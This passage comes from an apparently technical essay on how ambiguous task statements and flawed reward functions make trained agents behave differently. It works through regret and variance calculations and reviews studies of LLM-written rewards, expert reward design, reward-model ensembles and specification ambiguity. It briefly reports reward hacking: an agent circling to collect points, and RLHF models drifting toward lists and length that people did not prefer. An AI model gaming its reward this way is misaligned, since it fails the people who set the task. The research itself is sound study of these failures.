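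### The regret matrix

To find out how much the differences matter by the candidates' own standards, the designer can score every agent with every reward function. Let $\pi_i$ be one of the policies and $R_j$ one of the reward functions. The entry for the pair is the regret

$$M_{ij} = \max_\pi J_j(\pi) - J_j(\pi_i)$$

This is the same calculation as the shortfall of a demonstrator, applied to a trained agent. For the new building, the regrets in points are:

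| Plan | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (best for k = 20) | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Q (best for k = 10) | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| S (best for k = 5) | 0 | 7 | 35 |

Each plan has zero regret under the reward function that produced it, and the other entries are the reward lost by training on the wrong function. In the training building, every entry would be zero.

If the designer trains with $k = 5$ and the person meant $k = 20$, the robot loses 35 points. In the opposite case, it loses 10. The columns are in different units, so these losses can't be compared directly. As a share of the gap between the best and worst plans, both losses are 100%, because in each case the robot follows the plan that scores worst of the three under the reward function the person meant.

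With 10 candidate reward functions, the designer trains 10 agents and fills in the matrix's 100 entries. Once the agents are trained, scoring them takes almost no time if the records of each run include minutes, deliveries and damage. In a large environment, nobody knows the best possible return, so the designer has to use the best return any of the agents achieved. This makes the estimated regrets too low if every agent trained badly.

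Behaviour can also differ when every regret in the matrix is zero, because two routes may tie under every candidate and still differ in something that no candidate measures. It therefore makes sense to report visit distances alongside regrets. If the regrets are small but the visit distance is large, either the difference doesn't matter or all the candidates omit something that does. A person watching the two robots can probably tell which.

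All of these measures also depend on the building where the designer tests the robots. In a simple example from Gleave and colleagues, a person prefers place A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as the agent can reach A, nobody will notice the error. If A becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the place the person likes least. Some test environments should therefore block the option that the candidate reward functions rank highest.

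### Separating the reward from training luck

Two robots trained with the same reward function can still behave differently because of chance in training, so the designer has to work out how much of any difference in behaviour comes from the reward function and how much comes from chance.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* states the problem as a formula. Let $J$ be an agent's score on some measure and $f$ the reward function that trained it. Then

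$$\text{Var}(J) = \text{Var}_f\big( \mathbb{E}[J \mid f] \big) + \mathbb{E}_f\big[ \text{Var}(J \mid f) \big]$$

The first term on the right is the variance between reward functions, after averaging over many training runs with each. The second is the average variance among agents trained with the same reward function, which comes from chance differences between training runs.

One shortcut is to measure luck by training one reward function with many random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training), and to measure the effect of the reward by training many reward functions with a single seed. The results then depend on which reward function and which seed were chosen. If the chosen reward function is unusually easy to learn from, for example, luck will seem not to matter. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* used this shortcut, and the resulting "shares" of the variance came out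 above 100% on several tasks.

The crossed design avoids the problem by training one agent for each combination of reward function and seed. The paper uses five of each, which makes 25 agents per task. To illustrate the calculation, suppose a designer trains the parcel robot with three values of $k$ and three seeds, then counts the parcels each robot breaks over ten runs.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
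|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 5 | 30 | 26 | 28 | 28 |
| k = 10 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| k = 20 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | 15 | 12 | 13 | 13.3 |

The designer first computes three "mean squares". The one for rewards measures how far the row means are from the overall mean, and here it is 532. The one for seeds does the same for the column means and is 7. The last one measures what remains after subtracting both the row and column effects, and is 2. The row means contain some leftover luck, because each averages only three robots, so the estimate of the reward's own variance subtracts it:

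$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{reward}} = \frac{MS_{\text{reward}} - MS_{\text{residual}}}{n_{\text{seeds}}} = \frac{532 - 2}{3} \approx 176.7$$

The same calculation for seeds gives $(7 - 2)/3 \approx 1.7$, and the residual variance is 2. The reward function therefore accounts for about 98% of the total variance, and the designer can be fairly confident that $k$ caused the difference in breakages. When an effect is small, the subtraction can give a negative number, which the paper sets to zero.

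The seed's share alone isn't a good measure of luck. Two robots with the same seed start with the same network weights, but different rewards lead them to different experiences, and the shared seed soon does little to make their training similar. Most training luck therefore ends up in the residual, along with any interaction, such as a reward function that trains well with some seeds and fails with others. With only one robot per combination, the design can't separate interaction from other noise. To judge whether the reward matters, it is safest to compare the reward's variance with everything else combined. In the example, the latter is 3.7, which is also the average variance within the three rows.

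A variance estimated from only five reward functions is very uncertain. The paper's estimates have wide intervals, and the reward's share differs greatly from task to task. If a designer can train only a fixed number of agents, using more reward functions with a few seeds each is usually the better way to estimate how much behaviour varies across the plausible set. Finding out whether two particular candidates differ requires more seeds for those two.

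The formula also uses only a single score, and two robots can get the same score in different ways. The designer can apply the same logic to visit distances instead. Nine robots make 36 pairs, of which 9 share a reward function and 27 don't. If the pairs with different reward functions are on average no further apart than the pairs that share one, there is no evidence that the reward function affected behaviour. To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the designer can shuffle the reward labels among the robots many times and count how often a gap at least that large appears.

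Two reward functions can produce clearly different behaviour even when they implement the same reading of the task. For example, two programs could both set $k = 10$ and differ only in their hints for training, yet one might produce a much better robot. The crossed design would correctly attribute this difference to the reward function, but it wouldn't show whether the reading was responsible. To separate the effect of the reading from other effects of the reward function, the designer needs several reward functions for each reading and several seeds for each reward function. If robots vary as much within a reading as they do between readings, the problem is in the code or the training, and asking the person about $k$ won't fix it.

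## How much behaviour has been found to vary

Measuring behavioural multiplicity directly would mean taking one vague task statement, collecting reward functions that pass an admission test, training several agents on each and comparing what the agents do. Experiments so far have each done only part of this. Some use reward functions from language models or human experts, but for tasks with a clear definition of success. Others have people turn a legal text into code, but don't train an agent on the result. The closest experiments use reward models, neural networks that learn from people's comparisons how to score a language model's answers.

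Most of these experiments found large differences in behaviour. But many of the differences come from mistakes rather than different readings of the task, and a designer can fix a mistake without asking anyone what the task meant.

### Rewards written by a language model

The most detailed measurements are in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. Its main tasks are small grid worlds in which the agent sees only the squares near it. In one, DoorKey-8×8, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and the environment gives no reward until the end. Agents trained on that reward alone rarely completed the whole sequence by chance, succeeding in 2.3% of their last 100 training runs.

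The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, to write a reward function that would help. They did this ten times and trained one agent on each function. The ten agents succeeded 58.3% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47.3 points. The largest standard deviation possible for ten success rates with that average is about 52 points, so most of the agents must have solved the puzzle either almost always or almost never. The agent that walked in circles to collect points was also trained on this task.

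The crossed design, with five reward functions and five random seeds, estimates how much of this variation came from the reward function and how much from chance in training for four tasks. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Task | Share of variance due to the reward function | Due to the seed | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor, a harder puzzle of the same kind | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
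| Reacher, a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–86) |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot that hops forward | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

The reward function explains nearly all of the variance on DoorKey-8×8. On the other three tasks, the interval for its share of the variance starts at zero, so the data are compatible with the reward function making no difference. KeyCorridor is the hardest to interpret because half of its variance is unexplained, and this could come from interaction between reward function and seed as well as from chance.

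For Hopper, the amount of training seems to matter more than the choice of reward. With the environment's own reward, agents averaged a return of 453 after 1,000 training runs and 882 after 1,600. Language-model rewards raised the 1,000-run average only to 485.

The averages are also unreliable. In one check, the researchers tried three thresholds for a warning that an agent had stopped improving. The warning could appear only after more than 1,000 trial runs, but the trials lasted only 500, so all three versions of the procedure were in practice the same. Yet their average success rates on KeyCorridor were 100%, 53% and 69%. Each average came from at most five agents, with newly written reward functions each time. A comparison of two readings of a task, with five agents for each, could easily show a 40-point gap unrelated to the readings.

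A small spread in success rates can also be misleading. On a task with six rooms to cross, the ten agents with language-model rewards averaged 0.5% success, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Nearly all of them failed nearly all the time, but their success rates would look the same even if each had failed in a different way.

### Bad code or a different reading

The large spread on DoorKey-8×8 is weak evidence that the task has many defensible readings, because "find the key, open the door and reach the goal" has essentially one. The researchers trained an agent on every function that passed a check for working code, without screening out functions that rewarded the wrong thing. When they examined the functions, they found two recurring faults. Some gave so much reward for routine steps that the reward for finishing hardly counted. Others reflected a misunderstanding of the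 environment, such as treating the numbers that stand for turning as compass directions.

Neither of these is what a person means when they ask for a door to be opened. Including only reward functions that led to success would have excluded most functions of this kind, and removed much of the variation in behaviour.

Better authors also reduce the spread. In a second experiment, the researchers wrote a fuller prompt that described every action and every available piece of information, and warned about the common faults. They gave it to Haiku 4.5 and to two more capable models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These are the success rates and standard deviations before any revision, with ten agents in each cell:

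| Author of the reward functions | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, basic prompt | 58.3% ± 47.3 | 31.2% ± 37.1 |
| Haiku 4.5, fuller prompt | 79.2% ± 41.8 | 52.1% ± 44.3 |
| Opus 5, fuller prompt | 91.1% ± 28.1 | 84.2% ± 21.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, fuller prompt | 99.5% ± 1.6 | 62.7% ± 39.9 |

On DoorKey-8×8, the standard deviation fell from 47 points to less than 2. The figures for Opus 5 exactly match those of nine agents that always succeed and one that succeeds 11% of the time, so a single bad run could account for its whole spread. The fall in standard deviation is what one would expect if the variation came from coding mistakes. If the ten functions had expressed different readings of the task, a better programmer would have coded each reading correctly and the agents would still have behaved differently.

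KeyCorridor fits this pattern less well. DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost no spread on the easier puzzle but a spread of 40 points on KeyCorridor. Results from the crossed design suggest that training is less predictable on KeyCorridor, though the intervals are too wide to be sure.

Revision can also remove bad functions. With up to three rounds of feedback from short training trials, Haiku 4.5 went from 58.3% to 97.6% on DoorKey-8×8, and the standard deviation dropped to 3 points. Some of this improvement came from the list of common faults in the revision prompt. When the prompt for the first attempt included the same list, revision changed the average by between −6 and +16 points depending on the model and task, and none of the six changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Simple selection also did well, reaching 92.3% when the researchers had Haiku write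 three functions, gave each a short trial and trained fully on the best one.

Once the bad reward functions are removed, agents on DoorKey-8×8 hardly differ in how often they succeed, but they may still behave differently. One might take a direct path and another might wander, and a success rate can't distinguish them. Such differences matter when the task is ambiguous. For example, the parcel robots with $k = 5$ and $k = 20$ both deliver all 10 parcels, so a success rate can't distinguish them either.

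A screen based on success also needs a valid measure of success. The revision procedure automatically warned about any function that produced high reward with little success, a reasonable sign that the agent was collecting reward without doing the task. The running and hopping robots had no success test, so their recorded success was always zero and the warning appeared in every round. The language model responded by removing parts of the reward function that had been helping.

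### Rewards written by experts

Human authors might seem safer, and on DoorKey-8×8 they were, since a hand-written function reached 100%. On KeyCorridor a hand-written function reached only 29%.

Booth, Knox and colleagues ran a larger test of human authors in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to produce the best agent they could for a task called Hungry Thirsty. Eighteen of the participants were doctoral students or beyond. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. It can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The goal is to keep the agent from being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible.

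A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. The simplest correct choice gives 1 point when the agent is fed and 0 otherwise. Every available learning algorithm could learn from this reward function, but 97% of the participants added rewards for other things, usually for not being thirsty.

Booth and colleagues checked each submitted function by computing the best policy under it and comparing that policy's score with the best achievable. 83% of the functions passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners. So 16 of the 30 experts submitted a reward function that was wrong for at least some layouts of a toy problem.

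One participant's numbers show how this happens:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| Fed | 0.5 | 1 |

These rewards are highest when the agent is fed and not thirsty, which looks sensible. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but mostly not thirsty, and still gets roughly 0.45 points per step. If the food is three steps away, trips back and forth to eat yield about 0.6 points per step, so the agent makes them. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance of arriving before it gets thirsty and has to turn back. The trips then yield a little under 0.4 points per step, so the best policy is to stay at the water and go hungry.

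As in the parcel example, the layout determines whether the reward values affect behaviour. But Booth and colleagues told participants exactly how they would measure success, so a reward function that keeps the agent hungry is not another plausible interpretation of the task.

Most participants seem to have made the mistake for the same reason. About 83% described choosing numbers by ranking how good each state was. The learning algorithm adds the numbers up over a whole run, so a mediocre state that the agent can stay in forever may beat a good one that takes effort to reach. Only 30% mentioned this accumulation. A designer who collects reward functions from several experts should expect many of them to contain this error, and should check the best policy under each function in several layouts before concluding that the experts disagree about the task.

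Booth and colleagues then took 107 reward functions that participants had tried and whose best policy was correct in the easy layouts. They trained agents on each function with four standard learning algorithms (PPO, A2C, DDQN and Q-learning) and ranked the functions by the share of training time the agents spent fed.

The algorithms' rankings agreed little with each other. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.25 for PPO and A2C, and between −0.08 and 0.13 for the other five pairs of algorithms. With one of the reward functions, DDQN agents spent about 232,000 of a million training steps fed, while A2C agents spent 107. The gap remained when the researchers repeated the comparison 30 times.

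Even the settings of a single algorithm made a big difference. In a separate experiment with Q-learning and 5,196 reward functions, changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07. Some of this difference is expected because the discount factor is part of the return, so changing it can change which policy is best. But the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates, isn't part of the return, and changing it gave a tau of only 0.11.

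Low correlations can exaggerate the problem. If many of the reward functions perform about equally well, small amounts of luck will change their order. A score that covers the whole of training also penalises slow learners, even those that end up behaving perfectly. Still, it would be unwise to assume that behavioural multiplicity measured with one learning algorithm will be the same with another. If two parcel robots behave differently when trained with PPO but not when trained with DDQN, the choice of algorithm is part of the explanation.

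### One speed limit, 52 programs

Legal rules usually lack the official measure of success that DoorKey and Hungry Thirsty both have, so they leave more room for people to differ in good faith, even when the rules look precise.

*Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti, reports an experiment in which 52 programmers automated the enforcement of speed limits (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013). Each programmer, working alone, received a record of a car's speed during an hour-long commute and the limits along the way, and wrote a program to issue tickets. The programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the University of Oxford blog Practical Ethics.

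The programmers all had exact numbers, so they could easily tell when a car was over the limit. But they had to decide whether a long stretch of speeding is one offence or each reading is a separate one, whether a car that creeps over the limit downhill on cruise control deserves a ticket, and whether the program should follow the letter of the law or tolerate small excesses as a police officer would. The speed limit was written for officers who catch a fraction of offenders and use discretion with the rest, so its drafters never had to settle these questions.

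Nobody trained an agent on the programs, but the result is easy to predict. Suppose a self-driving car loses 1 point per ticket and drives slightly over the speed limit for ten minutes, while its sensor takes a reading every second.

| Rule in the program | Tickets for ten minutes of slight speeding |
|---|---|
| One per reading above the limit | 600 |
| One per unbroken stretch above the limit | 1 |
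| None for small excesses | 0 |

With the first rule, the car loses points for every second of speeding, so it has a constant reason to slow down. With the third, it would settle just inside the tolerance. The second has the strangest effect, because it deducts a point only when the car goes over the limit. Staying over the limit loses nothing more, but slowing down briefly and speeding up again loses another point. A car trained on that rule would rarely start speeding, but once it did, it would keep speeding for as long as it could. A sensible person could plausibly write any of the three rules, and a passenger would notice the difference within minutes.

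When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, and she would agree only if she could build in an exception for herself. This is a reason for caution about asking authors to vouch for their own code, because a program can fairly represent a rule's wording and still not be what its author would want in practice.

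The speed-limit study doesn't report how many of the 52 programs contained ordinary bugs. A later experiment makes it easier to separate mistakes from differences in interpretation. For *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) had 15 teams turn an excerpt from United States bankruptcy law into a tool that advises debtors. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student.

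The part of the excerpt on debts from fraud, family support payments and student loans has a definite answer. A correct tool handles each type of debt separately, since one person may have all three. Only two of the 15 tools did this. Several teams thought the law forgave debts from fraud if the debtor enrolled in school. Adding a law student didn't help much, as one of the six teams with a law student got this part right, compared with one of the nine without.

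Bankruptcy can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship", and courts have used more than one standard to decide what that means. Six of the teams' tools repeated the phrase and left the user to interpret it, five replaced the courts' standards with stricter and more exact ones, two borrowed a definition from disability law, one left out the hardship exception, and one told the user to see a lawyer.

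Even here, borrowing from disability law and leaving out the exception are just mistakes. The five stricter tools are more interesting because they all came from teams with a law student who knew the phrase was ambiguous. These teams all made the rule stricter because a sharp cut-off is easier to program. Many of the law students replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled loans for people above it.

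The same pressure applies to reward functions. Counting broken parcels takes one line of code, while defining "handled with care" takes a lot of thought, so independent authors will tend to use the count. Their agents may then behave alike because the authors took the same shortcut, not because the task statement was clear.

### Reward models trained on the same comparisons

Reward models come closest to what statisticians would recognise as a plausible set, because researchers can train many of them on the same data and check that they fit held-out data about equally well. Researchers can then test whether these models lead to different behaviour.

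Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used T5, a family of language models from Google. They trained five copies from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text that the model reads. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each copy to score answers, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stick to the facts of an article.

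At the largest size, the 25 models for Reddit summaries predicted which of two summaries people preferred with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models for the assistant task averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. These accuracies are too close to give a reason for choosing one model over another, but the models could still disagree often. By the bound that Marx and colleagues use for classifiers, two models each wrong on 28.6% of comparisons can disagree on up to 57% of them.

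The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$ selection, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With 16 answers, two reward models that started from different copies of T5 picked different winners more than half the time, at all three sizes and on both the Reddit and assistant tasks. Random picks would differ 94% of the time, so the models agreed more often than chance, but a user would often have received a different answer depending on a random seed.

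Reward models may pick different winners from 16 answers simply because two of the answers are almost equally good. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by having the other reward models score each winner. Models that shared a starting copy with the one that picked the winner rated it fairly highly, but models from a different copy rated it significantly lower. So the disagreement wasn't only about near-ties, and a designer who varied only the second stage of training would have underestimated it, as Marx and colleagues did with their 1,100 regressions.

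Eisenstein and colleagues also trained the summarising model to earn high reward scores, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method usually includes a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. As training went on, the reward models' rankings of its summaries increasingly diverged, especially when the penalty was weak.

The parcel robots behaved differently only once they were in a new building. Here, training alone moved the language model towards answers unlike any that people had compared, and nothing ensured that the reward models would agree on those answers.

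One remedy is to combine several reward models into an ensemble and train on their average or median score, so that one model's odd preference counts for less. Eisenstein and colleagues used five at a time. For Reddit summaries at the largest size, the share of selected summaries that beat an ordinary one was:

| Reward used for selection | Share that beat an ordinary summary |
|---|---|
| A single reward model | 85.3% |
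| Five models from the same starting copy | 87.3% |
| Five models from different starting copies | 90% |

The judge here was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have overrated all three. A separate language model, not trained on those comparisons, also rated the ensembles above single reward models. But its ratings showed more cases in which further training made the answers worse while their reward scores kept rising.

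Ensembles did not correct errors that all their members shared. In the comparisons for the assistant task, about 8% of answers were lists, and people didn't prefer them to other answers. After training with any one of three of the five reward models, or with the ensemble of all five, about half of the answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original. Models trained to write factual summaries wrote shorter ones and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has less room for error.

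All the reward models had learned to give high scores to something that people had not asked for, so the ensemble did too. This is an observed case of the problem in the hypothetical example of the sleeping patients.

In some ways, this experiment gives the best available estimate of how much behaviour can vary when the evidence can't separate the reward functions, but it has two limits. The seeds were arbitrary, so the 25 models don't correspond to 25 things a person might have meant, and nobody could ask a user in words to choose between them. The reward models also had at most 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The disagreement persisted between 220 million and 3 billion parameters, but that is a narrow range from which to predict what much larger models do.

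### Different networks with the same behaviour

A random seed can also change an agent's internal workings without changing its behaviour. Two of the identically behaving policies that Gross and colleagues found would differ considerably inside, but those differences would not count as behavioural multiplicity.

Those policies were meant to agree, because they all had the same behaviour to copy. The three parcel robots agree in the training building only by accident, and checking every state they visit there would not reveal that they were trained to different standards of care.

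Internal differences between agents can be worth investigating even when the agents behave identically. If one robot steers by markings on the floor and another by the position of the walls, a sensible next test is to run both in a building with a repainted floor.

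## When disagreement among the candidates shows that the intent is unsettled

Suppose a designer asks a language model for 20 reward functions for "Deliver the parcels quickly and without damage" and trains several robots on each. In the new building, 12 of the functions lead to plan P, five to Q and three to S. Training several robots on each function rules out luck in training as the cause of the split. The split may mean that the person who stated the task needs to say more about damage, but a language model that makes coding mistakes could also produce it from a clear statement.

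Nearly all the evidence on how to interpret disagreement among candidate reward functions comes from code generation and chat. It supports treating disagreement as a reason to investigate, as long as the designer knows how much disagreement a clear task statement would produce. It gives little support for treating agreement as a sign that the statement was clear.

### Four causes of disagreement

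Often the person who wrote the task knows what they want, but the words don't convey it. A pharmacist who writes "without damage" may be certain that a broken vial is worse than an hour's delay. The statement has several readings, but the pharmacist means only one, and asking a single question would reveal which.

An author who has never weighed a broken parcel against a 12-minute delay can't answer that question. They have no value of $k$ for the designer to discover, even by studying their words more closely.

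A task may also come from several people who want different things. The depot manager might care mostly about speed, while the person who handles complaints cares mostly about breakages. Each can say clearly what they want, but no single reward function will satisfy both.

The last possibility is that the person or language model that wrote the reward functions made an error. In the DoorKey experiments, such errors seemed to explain most of the variation between agents. Asking the task's author about damage won't help if the code mistakenly adds points for broken parcels.

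These causes call for different remedies, so it is worth finding out which one is at work:

| Cause | New samples after a clarification | One author, asked twice | Several people, asked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement has several readings | Agree | Same answer | Same answer |
| The author hasn't decided | Agree | Different answers, or none | Varies |
| People want different things | Agree | Same answer | Different answers |
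| The generator made an error | Still disagree | Same answer | Same answer |

The table treats each cause separately, but a real task may have several at once.

### Clarifying the statement and sampling again

The designer can run the first check without asking anybody. They add a sentence that settles the suspected ambiguity, sample new reward functions and see whether the disagreement goes away. For the parcel robot, the results might look like this, with 20 reward functions in each row:

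| Sentence added to the task statement | Plan P | Plan Q | Plan S | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 5 | 3 | 58% |
| "The parcels are brown." | 11 | 6 | 3 | 62% |
| "Never break a parcel to save time." | 19 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| "Break a parcel only if that saves at least ten minutes." | 1 | 18 | 1 | 19% |

The last column gives the share of all 190 pairs of reward functions that lead to different plans. The sentence about brown parcels is a control, which shows that extra text alone doesn't make the samples agree. Each of the two real clarifications makes most samples agree, but on a different plan, so the original wording left both plans open. The 10% to 19% of pairs that still differ give a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from errors.

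If the third row had also been 12, 5 and 3, the designer would have reason to suspect the code. But the clarification might also have settled the wrong point, so the designer should read a few of the programs before concluding that the generator is at fault.

This check can't show what the author wants. A clarification makes the samples agree whether or not anyone wants what it describes, so the designer can only distinguish the other three causes by asking people.

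To find out whether an author has decided, the designer can ask about the same trade-off twice, some days apart and in different words. They could ask, for example, whether one broken parcel is acceptable if the run finishes 12 minutes sooner, which is the choice between P and Q. An author who says yes and later says no probably hasn't decided. If the author says either plan is fine, the disagreement is harmless. The check can fail if the first question prompts the author to make up their mind, since the second answer will then match the first.

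With several people, the designer compares how much answers differ between people with how much each person's answers vary when the question is repeated. Suppose a pharmacist would accept 20 minutes of delay to save a parcel, and says 18 when asked again, while a bookseller says 5 and then 6. Each person's answers vary so little compared with the gap between them that the two must want different things. If the bookseller had said 5 and then 20, the gap would be much weaker evidence of that.

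### Detecting ambiguity from sampled programs

The best case for sampling comes from code generation, where running a program on many inputs takes little compute. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that asks a question when a language model's programs for the same request behave differently. One example is the request "Write a function to sort a list of elements", which doesn't specify whether the order should be ascending or descending.

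The system first has the language model write some test inputs, then makes many more by changing these slightly at random, such as by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It samples several programs for the request and runs them all on these inputs. If every program gives the same outputs, the system treats the request as clear and returns one of them. If any outputs differ, it groups the programs by behaviour, shows the model one from each group and asks it to write questions that would settle the difference. For the sorting request, the system asked only whether the order should be ascending or descending.

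Mu and colleagues applied this to 427 short Python problems. The system flagged 140 of them and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people answered the questions, with three people assigned to each problem. These are the shares of problems that GPT-4 solved:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 70.96% |
| GPT-Engineer, a tool that asks questions about every request | 73.77% |
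| ClarifyGPT, with answers from people | 80.80% |
| ClarifyGPT, with answers from a language model | 78.69% |

The gain over GPT-4 alone is about 42 problems. Asking only about the flagged requests also worked better than asking about all of them, but the two tools write their questions differently, so the flag may not explain all of the improvement.

However, the people who answered had seen the tests that would later grade the programs. They worked out from the expected outputs what the request must have meant, rather than reporting what they wanted. The language model in the last row had no wishes to report either, and its answers, based on the same tests, did almost as well. The experiment therefore shows that extra information helps when programs disagree, but not that the flag identifies unclear requests, because Mu and colleagues don't report how many of the 140 flagged requests, or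 of the other 287, were ambiguous.

False alarms are also likely, because a single odd program is enough to trigger the flag. Suppose a request is clear, but each program has a 5% chance of containing a bug that changes some output. With 20 independent programs, the chance of at least one such bug is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The system would then ask unnecessary questions about nearly two thirds of such requests.

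A graded measure avoids this. Semantic entropy uses the share $p_i$ of the programs that fall into each behaviour group $i$:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy is 0 when all the programs behave alike. It is 0.20 when one program in 20 behaves differently from the rest, and 0.69 when the programs split evenly into two groups. ClarifyGPT flags any value above 0, but a designer could choose a higher threshold, such as the entropy that clear requests usually produce.

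The same test would work for reward functions if the designer replaced programs with trained agents and test inputs with environments. The readings have to lead to different behaviour in those environments, which rules out the training building. Each comparison would also take hours of training instead of a fraction of a second.

### Disagreement between chat models

Companies that make chat models often write long documents describing how the models should behave. If a document is unclear, models trained to follow it might answer the same request differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*.

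Zhang and colleagues had language models write more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50%, with no caveats, so a helpful answer would not be honest. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. For each request, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value and used the larger as their measure of disagreement. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

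Disagreement among the twelve models can't show whether a document is unclear, because their makers want different things. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, for instance, while OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked separately at five OpenAI models, which were all supposed to follow the same document, OpenAI's Model Spec. Three language models, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, read the whole document and judged whether each answer complied with it. Since o3 was also one of the five models, it judged its own answers too.

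The judges' majority verdict went against all five answers in 9.7% of requests with high disagreement, compared with 0.7% of those with low disagreement. A verdict against an answer could mean that it broke the rules or that the judges couldn't tell, so these figures don't measure rule-breaking alone.

Varied answers should make it easier for at least one to comply. If five quite different answers all fail, the document may be at fault because no answer can satisfy every rule. Zhang and colleagues found such requests, where giving the information would break a safety rule and refusing would break the rule to assume that users mean well.

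Disagreement was therefore a good way to find problems in the document but a poor way to judge any particular request, since at least one answer passed in about 90% of the high-disagreement cases. Sometimes all of them passed, as when a user asked how to build self-defence tools. All the models refused to explain how to make a gun, but some suggested safer ways to stay protected while others offered nothing more. The document allowed both responses. OpenAI may not have decided which it prefers, or may be happy with either.

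The judges didn't agree closely with each other either. Any two of them gave the same verdict on about 72% of answers. Judges that flagged answers at random, at the rates these judges did, would have agreed on about 52%. Fleiss' kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the judges achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.72 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.42$$

Zhang and colleagues call this moderate, but it greatly affects the result. If an objection from any one judge counts as a failure, the share of high-disagreement requests on which all five answers fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%.

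Most of these conflicts came from judges reading the rules differently. One user wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. A designer who uses language models to judge reward functions should expect the same problem, because task wording that leads to different reward functions may also lead to different verdicts on them.

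The figures describe the Model Spec of April 2025. OpenAI reorganised it around five values in October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The new version updates the account of which instructions take priority when they conflict, so some of the contradictions may be gone (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). But the change may be small in practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar, and complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

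### Agreement on the wrong reading

ClarifyGPT's test relies on a model producing different programs when a request has different readings. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample in which a request asks for a program that removes repeating connections from a graph. This could mean removing all copies of any connection that appears more than once, or keeping the first copy and removing the rest. The request includes a worked example that fits only the first reading.

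Jia and colleagues sampled 20 programs from the language model DeepSeek-V3, and all 20 kept the first copy of each repeated connection. The semantic entropy was 0, so ClarifyGPT would have treated the request as clear and returned a wrong program. After Jia and colleagues' system, SpecFix, added the sentence "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input", DeepSeek-V3 wrote a correct program every time.

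So the samples can all agree even when the statement has two readings and the model has chosen the wrong one. The worked example revealed the mistake here by giving independent evidence of the author's intent. A demonstration or a comparison between two runs could do the same for a reward function.

A majority vote among the candidates can also pick the wrong program. In another task, the program had to swap the case of all letters and replace all vowels. DeepSeek-V3 swapped the case of only the consonants in 90% of samples, although the worked example showed that vowels should change case as well.

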